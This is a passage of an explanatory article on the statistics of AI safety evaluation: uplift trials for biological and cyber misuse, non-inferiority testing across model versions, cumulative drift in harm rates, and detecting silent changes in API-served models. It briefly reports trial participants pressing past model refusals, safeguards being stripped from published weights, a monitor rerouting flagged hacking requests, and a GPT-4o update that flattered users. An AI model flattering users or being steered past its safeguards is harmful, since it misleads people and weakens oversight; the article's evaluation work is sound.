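The margin also needs a scale, such as a risk ratio or percentage points. The Active Site trial's interval for the risk ratio extends to 2.62, so the models would be cleared if the limit were 3 but not if it were 2. In percentage points, the interval runs from about 10 points worse with models to 7 points better, which easily rules out a gain of 15 points, Righetti's example of a larger uplift. An official who chose the margin after seeing the results could therefore justify either clearing the models or not clearing them.

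A limit in percentage points suits an official who knows roughly how many people will attempt the task, because it shows how many more of them would succeed. However, this assumes that the trial's success rate applies to real attempts, and trial participants had a fully equipped laboratory and weeks of paid time. Real attempts are probably less likely to succeed, so a ratio may carry over to them better. Hong and colleagues note that experts have not agreed on how much uplift for novices is meaningful, so a regulator would have to set the limit without an accepted standard.

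Besides recruiting more people, researchers can make a trial more precise by choosing a task of suitable difficulty. They learn little if almost everyone fails in both groups. If nobody succeeds without the model and 10% succeed with it, about 80 people per group are enough to detect the difference. Researchers can therefore use a very hard task if they expect the model to make a large difference, but not if they expect it to add only a few successes to an already small number. An easier task produces more successes, but it is further from the harm that worries the regulator.

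The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and Righetti says it took four people more than a year of dedicated work. A trial four times as large should cost less than four times as much, because most of the costs were fixed. Righetti considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

### Trials that found more uplift, or found it only in places

Three other recent trials used different tasks and got different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on biology problems that they could solve at a computer. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a trial at RAND for Britain's AI Security Institute, using simulated attacks on computer systems. Gupta and colleagues report a trial that Amazon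 ran before releasing a model, in which participants wrote plans for hypothetical attacks and experts scored them.

| Trial | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | About 17% correct with models, 5% without |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 | Mostly no significant uplift for complete attacks |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | Material uplift in one of four weapons domains |

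Access to models raised the share of novices' answers that were correct by a factor of about 3.4, which is a large effect. Zhang and colleagues say that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models did better than experts who had only the internet.

The participants used some of the same models as those in the Active Site trial, so the difference in results probably comes more from the tasks than from the models. At a computer, a novice can pass on the model's answer without understanding it. On most of the tests, the best model alone scored higher than the novices who used it. In a laboratory, the novice still has to handle the cells. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps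 because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

The trial by Zhang and colleagues also has a weaker design than its narrow interval suggests. Ten people without a scientific background answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without models in a fixed rather than random order. Comparing each person's results with and without models removes differences in ability between the groups. But for predicting what other novices would gain, the sample size is still ten, however many questions each person answers. The other 47 participants typically completed one programming task each, with or without models.

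In the cyberattack trial, almost no one completed the harder attacks with or without AI, so those attacks provided little evidence about uplift. On the easiest attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. An 18-point gain could matter a great deal, but the trial was too small to confirm it. If the true rates were 30% and 48%, for example, detecting the difference would take about 111 novices per group, but the trial had only about 78 people of all skill levels per group.

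Aguirre and colleagues left the models' safeguards on. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up attempts. The trial therefore better reflects what people could do with the public product than what they could do if they got past its safeguards. Most of the gain for novices came in the first steps of an attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them basic skills and a reason to keep going, rather than an advantage at every stage.

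Amazon's trial had separate participants for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. In each domain, one group wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. A second group wrote a plan without the model, and a third wrote one with it. Comparing the third group's plans with those the other two groups wrote without the model gives the uplift for writing a plan from scratch. Comparing the first group's original and revised plans gives the uplift for improving an existing one. Four to six experts scored each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model.

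Gupta and colleagues decided in advance to call uplift "material" if at least one score rose by 10% or more of its scale and the rise was statistically significant for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological domain met this standard. Amazon then trained the model further, updated its filters and retested it before release, and the model no longer exceeded the limits.

This is the clearest example of a trial with a decision rule, but the rule protects much better against false alarms than against misses. In the chemical domain, 45 people wrote new plans with the model and 92 without. A trial with groups of that size can reliably detect a difference of about half a standard deviation. Gupta and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction for the many scores they compare, which with 20 comparisons would raise the smallest detectable difference to about 0.7 standard deviations. The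 rule also requires two significant results, which makes a miss even more likely. The model may therefore have provided real uplift in the three domains that did not meet the standard.

Comparing first and revised plans has the opposite weakness, because no group revised its plan without the model. The improvement on the second day therefore includes whatever people would have gained from another day's work. A medical crossover trial avoids this problem by giving half the participants the treatment first and the other half the treatment second. That would not work well here, because people who used the model first couldn't forget what they learned from it. It would be better to add a group that revises its plans using only the internet.

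### Why a trial can miss real uplift

Some people in the control group may use AI when they aren't supposed to. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that cheating is a bigger problem in these trials than in drug trials, where participants probably can't get the drug elsewhere. If a fifth of the control group secretly uses a model and benefits as much as the treatment group, the measured difference shrinks by a fifth. The model then looks safer than it is, and the trial needs 56% more people to detect the difference. If a fifth of the treatment group also ignores the model, the model looks safer still, and the trial needs almost three times as many people as it would if everyone followed the rules.

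Active Site supplied the computers and blocked AI tools on the control group's devices and network. In a survey at the end, only four of the 76 people in that group admitted to occasional AI use, and leaving them out did not change any conclusion. Zhang and colleagues recorded all use of models on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. The researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed also suggest keeping the groups physically apart and letting people admit to cheating after the trial without a penalty.

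A trial's result also depends on how skillfully people use the model. Participants in the Active Site trial had four hours of training in AI use, and 40% of those given models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped with a failed experiment. People who used the models more heavily did not do significantly better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, the models scored higher without human help, which suggests that users left some of the models' ability unused.

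A trial with ordinary users estimates what people can do with a model now, but a regulator may want to know what they could do after a year of practice. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees report that readers often confuse the two. A developer could add a group that gets extensive coaching. If that group does much better, the result for ordinary users is a poor guide to the later risk.

The participants also stand in for people researchers can't recruit. Most trials use students or other novices, who are available and safe to work with, but someone with training may be closer to being capable of serious harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from a model than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

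The evidence is mixed on whether experts gain more from a model than novices do. In OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, the biologists gained more than the students, while in the cyberattack trial the novices gained more than the technical participants, but these differences were not reliable. More recently, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported a trial with 33 participants in which PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone. That gain was significant, although even the best plans were not fully viable. A finding of little uplift among novices therefore does not justify the same conclusion about experts. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials with expert teams now, although experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to score.

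Even a perfect trial covers only the route to harm that it tests. A model might give people no help with laboratory work but a great deal of help with choosing a target or obtaining materials. The Active Site trial supplied the materials, so it could not measure help with obtaining them. A comparison of averages can also miss the few people whom a model makes much more dangerous. If a model makes one person in 200 far more capable and does nothing for the rest, a trial with two groups of 75 will probably not detect the effect.

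Readers often can't check for these problems because developers publish too little. One person whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that model cards, the documents released with a model, often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or wrote a plan.

### Whether trials should aim for statistical power

Some researchers think that uplift trials should not try to draw statistical conclusions. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had no laboratory experience. All ten tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, five with ChatGPT and the internet and five with only the internet. Three people with ChatGPT and one without it completed the procedure at the first attempt.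 After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. Staff helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap.

With five people in each group, a one-sided test would be significant only if the result were at least as lopsided as four successes to none or five to one. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They would rather record where participants go wrong and how participants use the model. For example, an earlier version of ChatGPT that they tried often gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. Observations like this could help developers decide which kinds of assistance to restrict.

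As a rule of thumb, they suggest giving the model to a number of people equal to one divided by the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means 100 people, because researchers should be able to observe successes that occur about 1% of the time. But 100 people have only a 63% chance of producing at least one such success. A 95% chance requires 299 people, the same number as for a harm rate of one in 100.

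*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) takes nearly the opposite position, with 33 guidelines that set stricter statistical standards than most fields use. For new claims about the effects of AI, the threshold is p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. The stated reason is that false findings do lasting damage in a young field where researchers have many ways to analyse their data. The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, which requires about 170 to 300 people per group for 80% power at the 0.005 threshold. Testing whether one kind of user gains more than another takes about four times as many. Half of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had no more than about 110 participants in total.

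The stricter threshold makes sense for claiming that AI has an effect, but it can make a safety trial worse. With the Active Site trial's numbers and a two-sided test, the chance of detecting a doubling would be about 28% at the usual threshold and 8% at the stricter one. Keeping 80% power at the stricter threshold would require about 540 people per group instead of 318. If officials treat a result that misses the threshold as reassuring, a stricter threshold will lead them to clear a larger number of dangerous models. For a claim of safety, the strict standard should apply to the upper end of the interval around the estimated effect. The guidelines partly allow for this by recommending that researchers report effect sizes with intervals and consider equivalence tests when they expect little or no effect.

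Romero-Severson and colleagues are right that a count of successes leaves out much of what we can learn from a trial. Part of their argument is that regulators don't currently need a yes-or-no answer from these studies, but Amazon used its trial to decide whether a model needed more safeguards before release. A description of ten people can't support that kind of decision, because even if none of the ten succeeded with a model, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 26%.

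A large trial can also collect the descriptive evidence. Active Site logged its participants' conversations with the models and their progress through each task, and found that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences. A small pilot is most useful before such a trial, to estimate how many people succeed without help. Active Site used pilot work and expert advice to estimate this rate, but overestimated it by a factor of almost three, which is the main reason its trial had so little statistical power.

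Both sides accept that developers can't run a full trial for every release. Four new leading models appeared while Active Site's trial was under way. Romero-Severson and colleagues would use large trials to find where models help people, then build automated tests of those points for later models. Righetti suggests running trials about twice a year with several models at once and using the results to check the cheaper tests in between. This would work only where a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model.

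## How long a result stays valid when models are replaced every few months

Developers now release models much faster than researchers can run trials on them. Anthropic made 12 models generally available between 5 February and 9 November 2026, an average of one every 25 days, according to its *Model deprecations* and *Release notes*. OpenAI added 18 text models to its API between February and November, not counting specialised cybersecurity versions, according to endoflife.date, a community-run list of product lifetimes. Google released 11. An eight-week trial that began on 1 September 2026 would have overlapped with 11 launches by these three companies.

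Results also take time to appear. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and its paper came out six months later. By August 2026 Anthropic had retired all the Claude models that the participants used. Participants also used o3 and GPT-5, and OpenAI will shut off developers' access to both on 11 December. Some models last less than half a year, such as GPT-5.3 Chat, which OpenAI offered to developers for 160 days.

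### When the treatment changes during a study

Participants in the Active Site trial started with the leading models of June 2025. Hong and colleagues gave the treatment group GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, which left 12 sessions with GPT-5 and five with Claude Opus 4.1. If GPT-5 could double the success rate of anyone who had it from the first day, and help in every session counted equally, the trial would have measured a gain of only about 31%. In practice it might have measured even less, because people who were already behind by day 28 had little time to finish.

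Paskov and colleagues explain that changing the model during a study does not make the comparison unfair if everyone in the treatment group gets the new model at the same time. But the result then applies to the set of models used over the eight weeks, not to any one of them. If some participants in the group get the new model while others still have the old one, they receive different treatments, and the estimate is hard to interpret.

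The alternative is to use the same version of a model throughout the study. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees want developers to guarantee this, if necessary inside a secure research environment, because a model can also change without notice. A fixed version suits a regulator deciding whether to restrict a particular model. But a changing set of models is better for estimating how much help novices could get in the summer of 2025, since real users would have switched to the new models too.

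### When a result carries over to the next version

Nobody can repeat every study for every release, so regulators have to decide when an old result still applies. This depends on what the developer changed and what the study measured. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a finding about what Mythos 5 can do also applies to Fable 5 if someone bypasses its safeguards. Harm rates have to be measured separately for each, because they depend largely on the safeguards.

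Findings that a model has a capability carry over to the next generation much more reliably than findings that it lacks one. If a model can write working instructions for a weapon, its more capable successor probably can too. But a model's inability to write them is weak evidence about the successor, which is the model the regulator has to decide on.

A developer's description of an update does not reliably indicate its effect on safety. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The company meant to improve the length of answers, but its automated monitoring detected more flagged content. Changes to settings can also affect test results. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 reasons before answering and mistakenly reduced the "Extended" setting too, which it restored on 4 February.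 Anyone who used that setting in the meantime to test the limits of the model's abilities could have underestimated them.

### Testing whether a new version is worse

A non-inferiority test can settle whether a harm rate carries over. If p₁ is the old version's harm rate, p₂ the new version's and M the margin, the number of prompts for each version is:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (M − (p₂ − p₁))²

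If both versions have a harm rate of 1% and the margin is half a percentage point, a test with a one-sided 5% error rate and 80% power needs 6.18 × 0.0198 / 0.005², or about 4,900, prompts per version. If the old version gives 49 harmful answers to its 4,900 prompts, the new one passes with up to 56. The 5% error rate is the chance of wrongly clearing a version that is worse by exactly the margin.

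| Old harm rate | New harm rate | Margin (percentage points) | Prompts per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.5 | 4,900 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.5 | 2,250 |
| 1% | 1.2% | 0.5 | 14,900 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.25 | 19,600 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.05 | 49,400 |

A slightly worse version can still be within the margin, but showing this takes about three times as many prompts. Sending both versions the same prompts reduces the number needed. If they share half of their failures, about 2,470 prompts are enough in the basic example.

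The tester needs access to the old and new versions at the same time, because a published result for the old one may come from a different scorer or different settings. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and it acknowledges that researchers then lose access to the model for comparative studies.

### How small declines add up

A series of models can pass every test while safety declines substantially, because each pass shows only that a version's harm rate is less than half a percentage point higher than the previous version's. Twelve passes in a row, one for each model that Anthropic made generally available in 2026, would be compatible with a rise in the harm rate from 1% to almost 7%. Statisticians who work on drug trials call this *biocreep*. It can happen without bad faith. If training a model to be more helpful also makes it slightly less likely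 to refuse, every update can add a little harm.

The problem is worse if the developer runs small tests and reports "no significant difference". Suppose the harm rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.15 percentage points with each update, and the developer compares each version with the previous one using 520 prompts per version. Each comparison has more than a 90% chance of finding no significant difference, but after 12 updates the harm rate has reached 2.8%. Comparing the last version with the first, on the same number of prompts, would detect the rise about two times in three.

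The remedy is to keep the reference fixed. If every new version must be less than half a percentage point worse than the original, the permitted harm rate stays below 1.5% however many versions follow. The regulator should replace the reference only with a safer version.

A fixed reference model is hard to maintain when developers retire models after a year. An absolute limit avoids this problem because the tester doesn't need the old version. Showing that a version with a true harm rate of 1% is below a 1.5% limit takes about 3,200 prompts. However, the scorer's mistakes no longer cancel out. If an AI judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers from both versions, the difference between their measured harm rates hardly changes, but each rate roughly doubles.

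### Borrowing data from earlier versions

Testing every version from scratch ignores what earlier tests found. A *hierarchical model* uses those results by assuming that the harm rates of different versions come from a common distribution. The estimate for a new version is then a weighted average of its own result and the average for earlier versions. If the tester works with logarithms of the harm rates, the weight on the new result is:

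w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ measures how much versions typically differ, and s is the standard error of the new result.

Suppose earlier versions averaged 1% harmful answers and typically differed from that average by about a fifth, so τ is 0.2. The new version gives 10 harmful answers to 500 prompts, a rate of 2%. The standard error of its log rate is about 0.32, so its own result gets a weight of only 0.29. The combined estimate is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.9% to 1.7%, while the new data alone would give an interval from about 1.1% to 3.7%. Borrowing from the earlier versions makes the 500 prompts as informative as 1,750 would be alone.

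But if the harm rate has jumped to 2%, the narrower interval excludes the true value. The method works only if the new version resembles the old ones. Google built each of Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash on the version before it, so borrowing between them is reasonable. Gemini 4 Argon, which became generally available six weeks after 3.8 Flash, was not a modification of any earlier model. Small differences between the Flash versions would not have shown how much Argon's harm rate might differ from theirs.

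Statisticians can protect against this by allowing for a chance that the new version is unlike the others. Suppose they set that chance at 20% and assume that such a version's harm rate could easily be several times higher or lower. A version like the old ones should give about five harmful answers to 500 prompts. If the new version gave 30, the old data would have almost no effect on the estimate. If it gave 10, the chance that it is like the old ones would still be 77%. If it gave none, that chance would fall to about 35%.

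This protection fails for rare harms. If earlier versions had averaged one harmful answer in 10,000 prompts, 500 clean answers from the new version would be likely whether or not it resembled them. The low estimate of harm would then depend almost entirely on data from the earlier models. Borrowing data from earlier versions is therefore useful for tracking fairly common failures through minor updates, but it is a poor way to rule out a rare harm in a new generation.

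### Rules for products that change

Medical regulators have long had to decide when a changed product needs new evidence, and some AI rules take a similar approach.

| Arrangement | Fixed beforehand | Trigger for new testing or review |
|---|---|---|
| US predetermined change control plan for medical devices | Planned changes, test methods and pass marks | A change outside the plan, or one that fails its tests |
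| Bioequivalence of generic drugs | Original drug, measures of absorption, limits of 80% to 125% | A major change in ingredients or manufacturing |
| EU Code of Practice, similarly safe models | A reference model with acceptable risk | Higher benchmark scores, new risk scenarios, or other changes that could raise the risk |
| AI developers' own frameworks | A threshold for how much a model or its use has changed | Crossing that threshold |

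Since 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a medical device. For example, the manufacturer of a program that reads X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from more hospitals. It states in the plan how it will test each retrained version, what results the version must achieve and what could go wrong. If a version passes, the manufacturer can release it without applying again. Companies can also get some new devices cleared by showing that they are equivalent to an existing one. To guard against drift, the law requires them to compare the new device with the version that the FDA originally authorised, not one since changed under a plan.

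An AI developer could use such a plan for new filters or further refusal training. It would not work for a new generation of models, because the developer would have to specify tests for abilities it does not yet know the model will have.

To show bioequivalence, the maker of a generic drug typically gives a few dozen volunteers both the generic and the original at different times, and measures how much of the drug reaches the blood. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two averages must lie between 80% and 125%. Because every maker compares its product with the same original, differences can't build up from one generic to the next.

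Applying limits this tight to harm rates would require large samples, with 20,000 or more prompts per version needed to rule out a 25% rise from a rate of 1%. Drug makers need far fewer volunteers because each one provides precise measurements of both products, whereas most prompts to an AI model produce no harmful answer from either version. A safety test needs only the upper limit, because a large fall in the harm rate is not a safety problem.

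The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets developers do less, such as skipping independent outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have completed the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The new model's scores on relevant quick benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must have no other reason to expect greater risk.

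The Code doesn't give a number for "negligible", so almost any model could pass a small test. Equal scores also mean little if both models are near the top of the scale. Righetti points out in the post for METR that models now beat experts on most of the biology benchmarks that companies once used to help rule out risks.

Developers use different triggers for reassessing their models. Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied during 2025, required a full assessment when a model reached four times the *effective compute* of the last fully assessed model. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in training methods. Six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation also triggered an assessment. Because the policy compared each model with the last one fully assessed, not the last one released, small increases accumulated. Three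 successive releases that each raised effective compute by 60% would have reached the threshold.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 relies more on judgement. It covers every new frontier model, updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability, and major changes in how people can use a model, such as publishing its weights. Neither company's triggers were designed to catch a change like the o4-mini update, which was supposed to affect only the length of answers. A quick test of the harm rate on every update, however minor, would cover such changes.

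### Trials that outlast one model

Righetti's plan to check quick benchmarks with a trial about every six months adds a schedule as a trigger for retesting. A model released just after one trial began would not be tested until the next, six months later, and that trial would take two months to run. If publication took another six months, as it did for Active Site, the result would arrive 14 months after the model's release. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the market for only 12 months. The trials would therefore mostly provide evidence about models that developers had already replaced, and regulators would need the benchmarks to apply that evidence to newer models.

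Checking the benchmarks against trials would itself take years. Over five years, two trials a year, each giving one result, would produce ten results to compare with benchmark scores. If the correlation between the scores and the results were 0.7, its 95% confidence interval would run from 0.13 to 0.92, even if every trial measured uplift perfectly. Testing several models in each trial would be faster, and Righetti notes that adding a model is straightforward once researchers have recruited the participants. But getting a separate result for each model requires a separate group of participants for each. If participants can use all the models, as in the Active Site trial, the trial gives one result for the whole set.

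Trials do not necessarily cost more than benchmarks. By Righetti's figures, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, while two leading biology benchmarks cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million, and most benchmarks become too easy for new models within months. AI companies could fund trials jointly, or government institutes could run them.

*Platform trials* reduce the number of participants by comparing several treatments with one control group. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested COVID-19 treatments this way, adding and dropping them as the evidence came in. Suppose researchers want to test four models, and 6.6% of people succeed without one. Four separate trials, each with 80% power to detect a doubling of that rate, would need 2,544 people. Sharing one control group would reduce that to 1,590. But if the control group does unusually badly by chance, all four models will look more dangerous than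 they are.

Each model's group also needs controls recruited over the same period. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees warned that even the same people would perform differently six months later, because they would be more familiar with language models. Comparing new participants with old controls would make it hard to separate such changes from the effect of the model. Keeping a control group without AI gives the platform a fixed reference, and a second control group could use the models already on the market.

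Righetti suggests a continuous trial for periods when regulators need constant evidence. It would keep recruiting people as new models appear. At Active Site's pace of 153 people every eight weeks, recruiting the 636 needed to detect a doubling would take about 33 weeks. Anthropic alone would release about nine models in that time. A trial of this size could show whether uplift is rising over the years, but could not clear individual models.

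Another of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees proposes using staggered launches as experiments, since companies often can't give a new model to everyone at once. If the company chooses the first users at random, researchers can compare them with people who are still waiting. This is cheap and could involve far more people than a laboratory trial. However, the company sees only what happens on its own service and rarely learns what people do with the answers.

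### Releases that can't be reversed

All of these designs let people use a model before the evidence about it is complete. Righetti accepts this only if the developer can tighten the safeguards later, the stakes are tolerable and the next trial is not too far off. OpenAI reversed the o4-mini update within days, but it had an earlier version to return to. Building new filters might take months, so Righetti wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are necessary. Tighter safeguards also can't take back instructions that someone has already obtained.

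After a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies or stop people from removing the safeguards. The test result has to hold for as long as anyone might use the model, including with tools and training methods that don't exist yet. Testers should therefore measure what the model can do without safeguards and after further training. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then tested it.

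A developer could also offer the model only through its own service until a trial has ruled out unacceptable uplift, and then publish the weights. The published model would be the one that researchers tested, as long as the developer made no further changes. But on a schedule of two trials a year, the wait could easily exceed eight months, and a developer competing to release the best open model would have a strong reason not to wait.

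## Whether a test of a model served over an API can be repeated

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can keep them and repeat a test years later. But most leading models are available only through an app or an *API*, which lets other software send requests to a model on someone else's computers. A tester can later send the same requests to the same product name, but the system behind that name may have changed.

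### What lies between the name and the answer

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. At each step of an answer, the model uses them to assign a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The service then picks a token according to its sampling settings. The most important setting is the *temperature*, which controls how often the service picks less probable tokens. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most probable one. Several other parts of the service also affect the answer.

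| Part of the service | What can change | What an outside tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training, or a different model | Request a dated version, if there is one |
| Numerical precision | Rounding the weights to save money | Usually neither see nor fix it |
| System prompt | Hidden instructions that come before the user's request | Write one over an API, though the provider may add its own |
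| Filters | Separate programs that block requests or answers | See some of the blocks, but not the rules |
| Routing | Which model or server gets the request | See it only if the service discloses it |
| Tools | Web search, running code | Often switch them off |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, penalties for repetition | Often set them, if the provider obeys |
| Server load | How many other requests arrive at once | Spread the test over several days |

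Providers do not always follow a tester's settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), which tests whether services run the model they advertise, examined 36 services offering two open models. Ten of the services used heavily rounded weights, added their own system prompt or ignored the requested temperature.

Routing is a particular problem for safety testers because their requests look suspicious. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), OpenAI's programming tool Codex sent requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2 when a monitor flagged them as possible hacking. Users saw a notice, but an automated test that ignored it would have recorded the weaker model's answers as the stronger model's. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the safeguards on its API differ from those in Codex, so a harm rate measured through one may not apply to the other.

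### Why answers vary with the randomness switched off

At a temperature of zero, the same request should always get the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces this to the way computers round numbers. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the result. For example, 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1, but (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when the computer adds it to such a large number.

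The same request to a model can give different results mainly because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums, and therefore the order of the additions. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user cannot see or control. Many engineers blamed the random order in which a chip's parallel parts finish their work, but Thinking Machines Lab shows that this is not the main cause, since a chip that repeats the same multiplication gets exactly the same result every time.

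The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model chooses when two are almost equally probable. Thinking Machines Lab asked an open model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that. When the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time taken for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

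If the rarer branch had led to a harmful answer, the model would have given that answer to 0.8% of identical requests, and a tester who sent the request once would almost certainly have missed it. Fixing the *random seed*, the number that determines the service's random choices, would not help because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls the sampling but not the numerical differences.

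It is less clear how much this affects overall test scores. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages between runs at a temperature of zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the numerical differences matter mainly for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all for those near 0 or 1. A request that the model firmly refuses should therefore get a refusal every time, but the model may refuse a borderline request in one run and answer it in another.

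When testers measure a harm rate at ordinary settings, this variation adds a little randomness, which a large enough sample averages out. It causes more trouble when they set the temperature to zero and assume one answer per request is enough.

### When a service changes under the same name

A lasting change to the service is more serious because a larger sample will not average it out. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because it made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The model's name had stayed the same, and OpenAI's tests before release had not measured flattery. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents that year in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a faulty update.

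A service can also change by accident. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in August and September 2025. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts, affecting 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one request go to the wrong servers. Another fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

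If a tester had sent 520 requests when the routing fault began, about four would have gone to the wrong servers, compared with about 83 in the worst hour. That number also depended on where the tester bought access. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests never rose above 0.18%.

A more recent case affected a product but not the API. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code between 4 March and 20 April 2026. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and added a system prompt that limited the length of answers. Users noticed a decline in quality, but Anthropic's tests did not reproduce it at first.

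The prompt had passed several weeks of internal testing before a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Miller calculates that detecting a difference of about three percentage points takes around 1,000 questions. None of the three changes affected the API, so a regulator who tested only the API would have missed them, and one who tested only Claude Code could have blamed them on the model.

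Users' complaints are weak evidence that a model has changed. In August 2026, people posting in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026) on OpenAI's forum reported that a smaller model was answering under the GPT-5.6 label. OpenAI said it was investigating, but the posts alone can't establish which model was running.

A change in a model's test score can be mistaken for a change in its ability. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. The two versions were openly different, as Chauvin and colleagues note, so this was not a silent change. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime", so the drop reflected a change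 in the model's usual answer rather than a loss of ability. Safety testers can make the same mistake if they treat a rise in refusals as a loss of dangerous knowledge.

### How outsiders detect a change

The simplest check is to measure the harm rate again, but it takes many calls. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 1% to 2%, with a two-sided 5% test, a tester needs this many calls on each date:

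n = 7.85 × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98] / 0.01² ≈ 2,316

Even then, the tester would not know why the rate had doubled. It would rise from 1% to 2% if every request became twice as risky, but also if a tenth of the requests went to a different model with a harm rate of 11%.

It takes far fewer calls to find out whether the service has changed at all. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers from a service with answers from a trusted copy of the model, or from the same service at an earlier date. They send both the same 25 prompts, about ten times each, and count how often two answers to a prompt have the same token in the same position. If both sources run the same model, an answer from one should match an answer from the other about as often as two answers from the same source match. The distance between the sources is:

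D = M₁₁ + M₂₂ − 2M₁₂

Here M₁₁ and M₂₂ are the average matches within each source, and M₁₂ is the average match between them. If 20% of positions match within each source but only 17% match between them, D is 0.06. The tester works out how often chance alone would produce a distance that large. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

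Newer methods need less text. Chauvin and colleagues send a single letter, "x", and record the probabilities the service reports for the first token of its answer. The probabilities vary slightly from call to call, so the researchers compare averages. The method can detect a single step of further training, but only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, reported the probabilities.

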